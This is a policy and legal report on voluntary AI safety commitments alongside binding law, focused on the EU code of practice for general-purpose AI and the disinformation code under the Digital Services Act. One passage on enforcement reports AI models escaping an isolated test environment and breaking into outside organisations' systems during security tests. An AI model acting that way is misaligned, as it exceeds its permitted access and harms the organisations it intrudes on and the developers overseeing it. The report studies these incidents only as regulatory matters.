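# Voluntary AI safety commitments alongside binding regulation: effects on legal obligations and credibility

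## What happens when a voluntary promise is added to a binding rule

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about AI risks that no law required. Leading AI developers began making such promises to governments in 2023. The European Union and California have since introduced legally binding rules on many of the same issues, and the largest developers now have both voluntary commitments and legal duties. A promise may strengthen or weaken the related legal duty. People who hear the promise may also press for more regulation or conclude that they can do without it.

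The EU's AI Act and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are a typical pairing of a binding rule and a voluntary promise. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026 and promised to have an independent external auditor assess whether their safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord specifies a method where the Act leaves much of the method to providers, but only the Act carries fines. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is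 not legally binding.

Companies make most of these promises, to several audiences. A company may make a promise to a government, as in Washington, or to the public, by publishing a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It may also sign a code of practice, which under the AI Act is a voluntary document that a provider can follow to show a regulator that it meets its duties. Governments also make promises to one another that they mean to keep but that create no legal duty, which diplomats call politically binding. A government can also make such a promise alone. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, yet Ronald Reagan announced that it would keep to the treaty's limits for as long as the Soviets did. Both sides then did so for several years (Guzman and Meyer 2010, *International Soft Law*).

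### The main AI promises and laws, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven leading AI companies give voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, whose later fact sheet Longterm Wiki reproduces.
- 1 November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration, a politically binding statement on AI risk.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
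- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on the safety frameworks of large developers.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine model providers, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported.
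- 29 September 2026: Leaders of six companies sign the White House accord.

The Seoul commitments went further than most of the early promises. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Breaking these promises carried no legal penalty. California law later required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. This is an example of hardening, the process by which a voluntary commitment gains legal force.

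### Hard law and soft law

Scholars of treaties studied such mixtures long before AI regulation, and their terms apply here too. In the simplest usage, hard law binds and soft law does not. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces that test with three dimensions, each of which can be high or low independently of the others. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so that others may judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that a third party has authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority to apply it.

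The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defined hard law as binding obligations that are precise and that delegate authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law covers arrangements that are weaker on obligation, precision or delegation. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopted this definition in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, and it suits the two AI arrangements well. The European duty to address large-scale harm is high on obligation, and it is also high on delegation, since the EU's AI Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. But it is low on precision, because many different safety programmes could count as addressing a risk. The accord creates no obligation and delegates very little authority. It has no enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV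 Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

So by this definition even the statute is partly soft, and its vagueness gives a promise something to do.

Legal positivists hold that a text either binds or is not law, with no degrees in between. Shaffer and Pollack concede that a judge must treat an instrument as one or the other, but argue that negotiators can choose how binding to make it. They add in a footnote that a non-binding text can still affect how a judge reads a binding one. For AI promises, this effect may matter more than how binding the promise itself is.

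### Alternatives, complements, antagonists

Shaffer and Pollack distinguished three relations between hard and soft law. In the first, the two are alternatives. Hard law makes a commitment more believable because breaking it has more serious consequences, but states bargain over it fiercely and find it difficult to revise. Soft law is easier to agree on and adapt, and parties may promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. It is also the only kind that companies and other non-state bodies can make by themselves. In the second relation, the two are complements, as when a non-binding text prepares the way for a treaty or fills gaps in an existing one.

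Scholars had studied both of those relations thoroughly by 2010. Shaffer and Pollack added a third, antagonism, in which states adopt soft law to weaken hard law they dislike. Earlier writers had assumed that the parties shared a gain from cooperating, and had asked which instrument would best secure it. They had paid little attention to cases where powerful parties disagree about who should carry the burden and have more than one forum in which to press their view. In one such case, concerning cultural policy, the EU faced possible litigation under World Trade Organization rules. It and other countries first obtained non-binding declarations on cultural diversity in the Council of Europe and UNESCO. In 2005 they signed a binding convention, though it provides only for voluntary conciliation of disputes. Shaffer and Pollack note that legal instruments are not themselves actors, and that it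 is people who use one text to undermine another.

The legal scholar Margaret de Guzman objected that international law often develops through conduct that conflicts with its accepted interpretation, so some antagonism is normal. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Shaffer and Pollack distinguished soft law that fills gaps in a rule from soft law that challenges the rule's underlying principle. They granted that no clear line separates the two, but replied that the second kind is more common than the literature had acknowledged. The line is also hard to draw for AI, because a company that publishes its own interpretation of a vague duty may be working out the duty in good faith or trying to narrow it, and the text could look much the same in either case.

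This theory concerns states, which are generally bound by an agreement with each other only if they meant to be. A company has less control. If it misleads people about its own conduct, they may be able to sue it for deception, and a court may hold it liable even if it never meant to bind itself.

### Four effects on a legal duty

A voluntary promise can add detail to a vague legal duty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to help other states obtain nuclear weapons but is vague about exports. In an example Guzman and Meyer use, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of 45 states, wrote non-binding guidelines that supply the detail. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar function under the AI Act. Evidence that a promise has this effect would be a regulator's decision, a court judgment or official guidance in which a company is measured against it.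 A company's own assurance that its promise reflects the law is weak evidence.

A promise can also add to the duty, as when a company agrees to outside audits that no statute requires. Keeping the promise does not by itself show that it added anything. Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, where conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. A company that audited its models before it signed, and continues to audit them, has complied with a promise that added nothing. Showing an addition requires a comparison with the company's earlier conduct or with similar companies that did not sign. Even then, the companies that sign may be those that would have behaved well anyway.

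Narrowing works in the opposite direction, with the makers of promises weakening or removing them when the promises gain legal force or are about to. Among states, Shaffer and Pollack found that once a soft-law forum is linked to hard law, the parties share less information and bargain more strategically. A company would probably react similarly once its lawyers learn that a regulator can enforce its published framework. Narrowing can be looked for by comparing the dates of successive versions of a document with the date the law began to apply. A weaker version published shortly before that date suggests narrowing but doesn't prove it. Developers also revise their frameworks when an old test turns out to be useless, so it helps to check whether developers outside the law's reach made the same change.

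A promise displaces law when it makes a statute less likely to pass, or a regulator less likely to strengthen or enforce one. After the White House meeting, Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord they signed acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the same measures into law. It therefore gives reason both to hope that promises lead to legislation and to fear that they replace it. Good evidence of displacement would include legislators citing a promise when they drop or delay a bill, lobbying records, and the fate of similar bills where nobody had made such a promise. Displacement is the hardest of the four effects to prove because it depends on what a legislature would otherwise have done.

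### What makes a promise credible

A promise can leave the law exactly as it was and still change whether people trust its maker. Guzman and Meyer treat the keeping of promises between states as a calculation. A state that means to cheat compares its short-term gain with the expected punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the sanction. It keeps its word when

*p* × *S* > *G*,

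where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the cost of being found out and *G* the gain from cheating. Because *p* and *S* multiply, a heavy penalty counts for little where nobody can see the breach. Suppose that skipping a set of promised safety tests would save a developer $10 million, and that exposure would cost it $50 million in lost business. If outsiders would notice one time in ten, the expected penalty is $5 million and skipping the tests pays. An auditor who raised the odds to three in ten would bring the expected penalty to $15 million, and the developer would do better to run the tests.

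For states, *S* has three sources: the other side may stop performing (reciprocity), it may strike back (retaliation), or others may stop believing the state's later promises (reputation). Guzman and Meyer emphasize reputation but note its weakness, which is that third parties often cannot observe what happened, and without a neutral adjudicator the injured side cannot prove fault. The accord's promise of outside audits has the same weakness, because its value depends on who the auditors are and what they may publish.

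All this makes soft law puzzling, since a treaty raises *S* and states often decline to use one. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations.

The least important explanation for why states choose soft law, in their view, is coordination. When no state has a reason to cheat, any agreed text will do, binding or not. A second explanation is that sanctions waste value. A state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation, but the injured side gains nothing from that loss, as it would from money damages. Hard law is therefore useful where it would turn a breach into compliance, but it adds to the losses where the breach would happen anyway. If the parties expect too many breaches of the second kind, they sensibly choose soft law. A third explanation is that soft law lets a leading state change an outdated rule without everyone's consent. The United States did this when it agreed to civilian nuclear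 trade with India despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and the group acquiesced in 2008. The last explanation concerns tribunals, whose rulings bind only the parties to a case but shape what every other state takes the law to require.

An AI developer that wants to keep its promises voluntary can probably best argue that binding rules become outdated, since tests written for one generation of models may be worthless for the next. But a developer could also use this argument to excuse breaking a promise for its own advantage. Guzman and Meyer distinguish states that break a rule to exploit their partners, hoping they won't notice, from states that break it openly to get it changed. A developer that announces a lower standard has at least accepted the harm to its reputation, so openness is a useful but weak sign of good faith.

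When a binding rule backs a voluntary promise, reporting duties and official inspections raise the chance that a breach is detected (*p*), and fines raise the penalty (*S*). Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This makes the promise safer to rely on, but keeping it reveals less about the company, because doing what a regulator would otherwise enforce is no evidence of how the company behaves without enforcement.

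### Four questions

The same questions apply to any pairing of a promise with a law, whether the subject is a language model, a factory or a reactor:

1. What does the binding rule require? A vague duty and an exact one leave very different room for a promise.
2. What does the promise add? The answer may be detail, a further undertaking, or nothing that the maker was not already doing.
3. By what route does the promise gain legal effect, if it gains any? A legislature may copy it into a statute, or a court may hear a deception claim. A regulator may accept it as evidence of compliance while keeping the right to reject that evidence. Some laws go further and create a presumption of conformity, under which whoever follows a given standard counts as compliant unless someone shows the contrary.
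4. What changed afterwards in conduct, in trust, or in the demand for law? These can move separately: a company may behave better while the public trusts it no more than before, and a legislature may lose interest in a bill although nobody's conduct has changed.

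## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. It lets these companies use their adherence to a voluntary code as evidence that they meet those duties.

The duties are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested it, and give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its abilities and limits. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template.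 The first two duties do not apply to openly licensed models unless they pose systemic risk.

Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the code. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of these models, who must evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking their own models to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. In addition, they must report serious incidents and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

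Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run, how long it must spend on them, or how much risk is acceptable. This lets providers choose the cheapest adequate method, but they can't be sure in advance that they have done enough, and the AI Office has to argue each case from a vague text.

### How the code came about

The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no codes of practice, and neither did the Council's or the European Parliament's version. Lawmakers added them in the closed final negotiations. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed subjecting the large models to "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. That phrase fairly describes what the Act now contains.

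Article 56 gave the drafters until 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to write the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The process had over 1,400 participants, and the experts worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and the results of 40 workshops, by the Commission's count. They delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

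The drafting process was unusual for a European rule. Standards bodies work by consensus, and companies had written most earlier EU codes of conduct themselves. The experts drafting this code could adopt wording that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Model providers still had the best access to the experts, through their own workshops, while other participants met the experts mainly in four large plenary sessions where few people could speak. The Act gives some support for this unequal access, since it invites providers to take part in drawing up a code and others only to support the process.

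The final code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

A company joins by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind it. Before the code could have legal effect, the AI Office and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, had to assess whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. From then on, a signatory could point to the code when the AI Office asked how it complied with the Act. CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's assessment.

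### Three degrees of legal effect

Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but the code's statement of objectives, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that doing so is not conclusive evidence. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company kept every commitment and still find that it had left a serious risk unaddressed.

A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and they take effect when the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to conform, so the regulator has to show that something is wrong. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until such a standard exists. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, likewise describe it as a help to companies while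 outside bodies develop technical standards. The stopgap may last a long time, because the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models when the code took effect.

Third, the Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states examines first.

| | Code assessed as adequate | Harmonised standard | Code with general validity |
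|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its effect | Assessment by the AI Office and AI Board | Citation in the Official Journal | Commission implementing act |
| If a provider follows it | Evidence, which the regulator may reject | Presumption of conformity | At least the same evidence |
| If a provider does not | It must show another adequate means | It must follow a code or show another adequate means | Disputed: perhaps no other means would do |

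Lawyers can read this last step in more than one way because of the word "approved". Under Article 53(4), providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" or a harmonised standard must show alternative adequate means of compliance. In the original text of Article 56(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the verb "approve" appears only beside the implementing act. Read literally, this means that even a favourably assessed code has no effect until the Commission passes such an act. The Commission seemed to accept this reading in one of its earlier explanations. But eight days after the experts delivered the code, it told providers in its guidelines that they could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

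The second reading is probably better. EU data protection law treats approving a code of conduct and giving it general validity as separate steps, and the AI Act's drafters seem to have borrowed from that law. The European Commission also described an assessment and an optional implementing act when it explained a later code on labelling AI-generated content. Under the literal reading, signatories would have had no approved code to rely on when their duties began.

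General validity could make the code the only accepted way of showing compliance, for signatories and everyone else, or leave it as one way among several. The first, stronger interpretation would let the Commission use one act to make the code compulsory in substance for a company that had refused to sign it. The best argument for this interpretation is that the implementing act would otherwise change almost nothing. However, Article 53(4) lets providers offer alternative means and makes no exception for codes with general validity. The literal reading of "approved" strengthens this objection, because only codes with general validity could then count as approved, and the clause on alternatives would have to apply to them.

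### What a signature changes

The European Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories keep to the code, according to its *General FAQ*. It can also count kept commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

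The Commission promised that for the first year from August 2025 it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. This concession was limited because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, whether or not they sign.

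Suppose that a developer with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion signed the code and released a model with systemic risk in September 2025, but was slow to finish the security measures in the safety chapter. In November 2025 the AI Office would have offered to help it catch up. In November 2026 the Commission could demand its documents and consider whether the delay breached Article 55. Breaking the code alone would not justify a fine, because the code imposes no obligations. If the Commission found a negligent or intentional breach of the Act, it could fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover, or €120 million. It could reduce the fine in light of the commitments the developer had kept.

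The second developer didn't sign the code. It designed its own security programme and must convince the AI Office that each part is adequate. Its maximum fine is also €120 million, but it has no record under the code to cite in arguing for a lower fine.

Below a turnover of €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the €15 million limit applies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15% of a year's sales. A small developer therefore faces a larger maximum fine relative to its size and is also less able to pay for its own compliance programme, so the ready-made method should be worth more to it than to Google.

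### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. An early version of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, and a later version lists 21. The Commission removed eight names, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and added one. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, so the removals hardly change the code's coverage of the most capable models. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but some of the eight may have turned out not to provide a general-purpose model.

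Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act doesn't clearly allow a provider to sign a single chapter in this way. Article 56(7) lets providers of less advanced models limit themselves to the Article 53 duties, whereas xAI left out the chapters that cover those duties. The Commission accepted the signature, so in practice the three chapters work as separate codes. A court is unlikely to examine the point, because a company that benefits from choosing a chapter has no reason to challenge it.

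Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the code neither extends existing duties nor creates new ones. The code is much more detailed than the Act, and a developer could reasonably doubt that Article 55 requires every measure in the safety chapter. But Meta can leave out a measure and argue that the Act doesn't require it. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from any of its duties under the Act.

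Large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had also not signed the code, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's later code on labelling AI-generated content has drawn more signatories, with more than 180 organisations according to Help Net Security, though it is open to far more kinds of business.

### Enforcement since August 2026

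The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in these matters, dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be a mistake, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

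One set of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but named none of them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some for months. Cooperation therefore seems to spare companies some paperwork, although she did not attribute this to signing the code.

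The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission was pursuing developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also noted that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second and then fine the company for not responding. In serious cases, it can also restrict the model's availability in the EU.

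In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left it with real internet access. Both companies had signed the whole code.

The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the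 Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) pointed out that the case may depend on whether the Act applies at all to models that escape during testing. The Act has exemptions for research before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the code doesn't go beyond the Act, as the Commission insists, signing it can't bring exempt research under the Act. The code could matter at the next stage, when the Commission asks whether the companies' precautions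 were adequate, because it lists in detail what they agreed to do.

There is little evidence so far about whether the code changed how companies behave. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained, shortly before enforcement began, how its safety work corresponds to the code. That doesn't show that the code changed any of the work. The July incidents are also weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how many would have happened without the code.

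### Is the code really voluntary?

The argument that the code isn't voluntary in practice rests mostly on what happens to companies that don't sign it. They may offer alternative means of compliance, but the Commission suggests that they compare these with the code, so it becomes the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler's account of the August requests supports this argument. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way, whereas the Act requires only that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Developers were also under pressure to help write a code they could accept, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was finished by 2 August 2025.

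On the other side, companies have refused to sign. Meta declined the whole code and xAI declined two of its three chapters, and neither has been fined for refusing. Signatories can also leave. The extra requests may simply reflect that a regulator that knows less about a company has to ask it more questions. The EU also had a direct way to make something compulsory. Article 56 lists the summary of training data among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office put it into a separate template that every provider must use, including those that signed nothing.

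Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have much less choice about how they meet their obligations. A company that doesn't sign but does roughly what the code describes will find it easy to explain its approach to the AI Office, while one that does something quite different will have to defend it. How hard that is will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to accept an unfamiliar method, and it has not yet published a decision on one.

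Pressure to sign the code differs from ordinary pressure to volunteer because the underlying obligations are binding. If the Commission withdrew the code, Meta would still have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it would know less about what would satisfy the regulator. The EU's disinformation code, by contrast, started out as a set of promises with no comparable statute behind it.

### Does it water down the Act?

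Other critics have the opposite worry, that companies helped to write an easy version of their own duties. The providers' private workshops with the experts lend this some support, as does the timetable. Signatures and official assessments all followed within about three weeks of the final text, which suggests that it was already acceptable to everyone whose agreement was needed. The lead members of the European Parliament acknowledged "intense lobbying" when the code came out, though they judged that the compromise kept the Act's core protections.

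A weak code could draw the regulator's attention away from the law. The Commission has said that it will focus on signatories' adherence to the code, so a company that follows the code may escape questions about a risk the code omits. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still apply Article 55 directly, but this safeguard only helps if the office has the staff and the will to use it.

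The AI Office has so far interpreted the code strictly. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office said there that developers' risk assessments should consider how people use a model after release, as well as tests before it. The office also limited the use of marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer discount a danger that other companies' models already pose, to exceptional circumstances with strict evidence. Companies that signed in 2025 thus face a more demanding interpretation in 2026 without having signed anything new. They could withdraw, but they would then have to justify their alternatives to the same officials. This is better evidence against the charge than the text of the code, because the regulator added content to the promise after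 companies had made it.

The AI Office's limited capacity is a more serious weakness. Soares reported in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In November several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement of both the Act and the code. They objected that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results. Dropping the code would not solve this problem, because Article 55 also leaves developers to evaluate their own models.

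## The EU code on disinformation and its move under the Digital Services Act

The EU's code on disinformation is older than the Digital Services Act, which now backs it. Its signatories could therefore revise their promises just before those promises gained legal weight, which signatories of the AI code could not do.

Online platforms, advertisers and other groups agreed on the first version of the code in 2018 as a form of self-regulation, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. The Commission called for stronger promises in 2021, and in 2022 the signatories produced a far more detailed version, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures on subjects such as political advertising, support for fact-checkers and access to data for researchers. Each signatory chooses which measures to subscribe to and reports publicly on how it carries them out. The EU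 also adopted the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, in 2022. The new code's preamble stated the aim of becoming a code of conduct under that Act, so the companies that signed knew that legal consequences might follow.

Twitter, now X, withdrew from the code in 2023. In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to assess the code for recognition under the Act, according to IRIS Merlin's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new lists of the measures the large platforms would sign up to. These lists were much shorter than the 2022 ones. The Commission and the Board endorsed the code on 13 February, and its recognition took effect on 1 July 2025.

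### How the Act gives the code effect

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks (Quaritsch, 2026, *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*). Neither article specifies how much fact-checking, if any, a platform must pay for.

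The Act gives the code effect in two ways, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. First, Article 35 lists adherence to a code of conduct among the measures that can reduce a systemic risk. A platform may stay out, but Recital 104, in the Act's preamble, suggests that the Commission may count an unexplained refusal against it. Second, Article 37 requires independent auditors to check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. After a negative finding, a company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and report to the Commission.

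A platform that follows the code is not presumed to comply with the Digital Services Act, as the Commission said when it recognised a similar code on hate speech (Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*). The same is true of the code for AI models under the AI Act, although that Act does not require a yearly outside audit of its signatories. Breaking a commitment does not in itself breach the Digital Services Act, but it can help the Commission show that a platform's measures fall short of Article 35. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

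Auditors check a company only against the measures it has signed. If a platform drops a measure, auditors can no longer fault the platform for failing to meet it, but the platform's duty under Article 35 stays the same.

### What the platforms dropped

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group that has itself signed the code, compared the measures that signatories subscribed to in 2022 and 2025. It identified 132 possible measures, counting each of the four commitments without measures as one. Across 11 services run by four companies, subscriptions fell 31%, from 845 to 581, or from an average of 77 per service to 53.

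| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
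| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Microsoft's three services account for 122 of the 264 dropped subscriptions, nearly half. TikTok cut 37% of its measures, Google 28% and Meta 13%. The overall cut of 31% is therefore a poor guide to what any single company did, and it would be 23% without Microsoft.

The total also understates the cut in commitments on disinformation itself, because platforms kept nearly all the measures in the three chapters on administering the code, which cover the shared website, a permanent task force and monitoring. In the remaining chapters, the average number of measures fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or 44%. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those to support researchers by 52%. More than half of the measures that platforms still committed to in 2025 concerned the code's administration.

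The count gives every measure equal weight, so it can't show how much each cut mattered to users. It also covers only promises, and a company may continue a practice it no longer promises. For example, LinkedIn left the whole fact-checking chapter but still has one fact-checking partner for all of Europe, according to *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a report by the European network of fact-checkers (EFCSN).

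### Legal exposure, cost and American politics

The timing is the best evidence that legal exposure drove the cuts. Democracy Reporting International says the companies reconsidered their promises because of the conversion. When LinkedIn dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, it cited "auditing challenges" and complained that such terms were too vague.

The companies had also just learned how strict the Act's audits could be. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that in 2024, the first year of audits, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about 18 of the 19 services audited, though they faulted only 11% of the individual obligations. A longer list of commitments would give auditors more to fault, which could mean more recommendations for the companies to answer and more evidence for the Commission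 to use under Article 35.

Democracy Reporting International finds the argument about audit risk weak. The code's measures are more specific than the Act and come with indicators, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool, so auditors should find them easier to check. That is true, but a specific promise is also easier to break. A company can dispute whether its measures were "proportionate" more easily than whether it built the repository of fact-checks it promised.

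Another binding rule, a new regulation on political advertising, explains part of the cut. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all their measures on political advertising because they do not accept political advertisements. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling them in the EU, saying the regulation's definitions were too broad to apply reliably. Democracy Reporting International argues that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. Without the political advertising chapter, the average still falls from 67 measures to about 49, or 28%.

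Cost explains which measures the companies dropped better than it explains when they dropped them. All four companies dropped the commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who want platform data, although the European Digital Media Observatory had already begun work on one. Microsoft Advertising dropped a promise to devote adequate money and staff to the code. Both would have cost about as much in 2022, when the companies promised them.

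Companies risk little by making promises that nobody checks, and early checks found poor reporting. In the platforms' first reports under the 2022 code, 55% of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. In December 2024 the fact-checkers' network concluded that most platforms had failed to show that they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively. Annual audits made breaches more likely to come to light, and so made the promises riskier to make. Some of the 264 dropped subscriptions were probably for things the companies were not doing anyway, so dropping them would have changed the platforms' practices less than the count suggests and made the lists of commitments more accurate.

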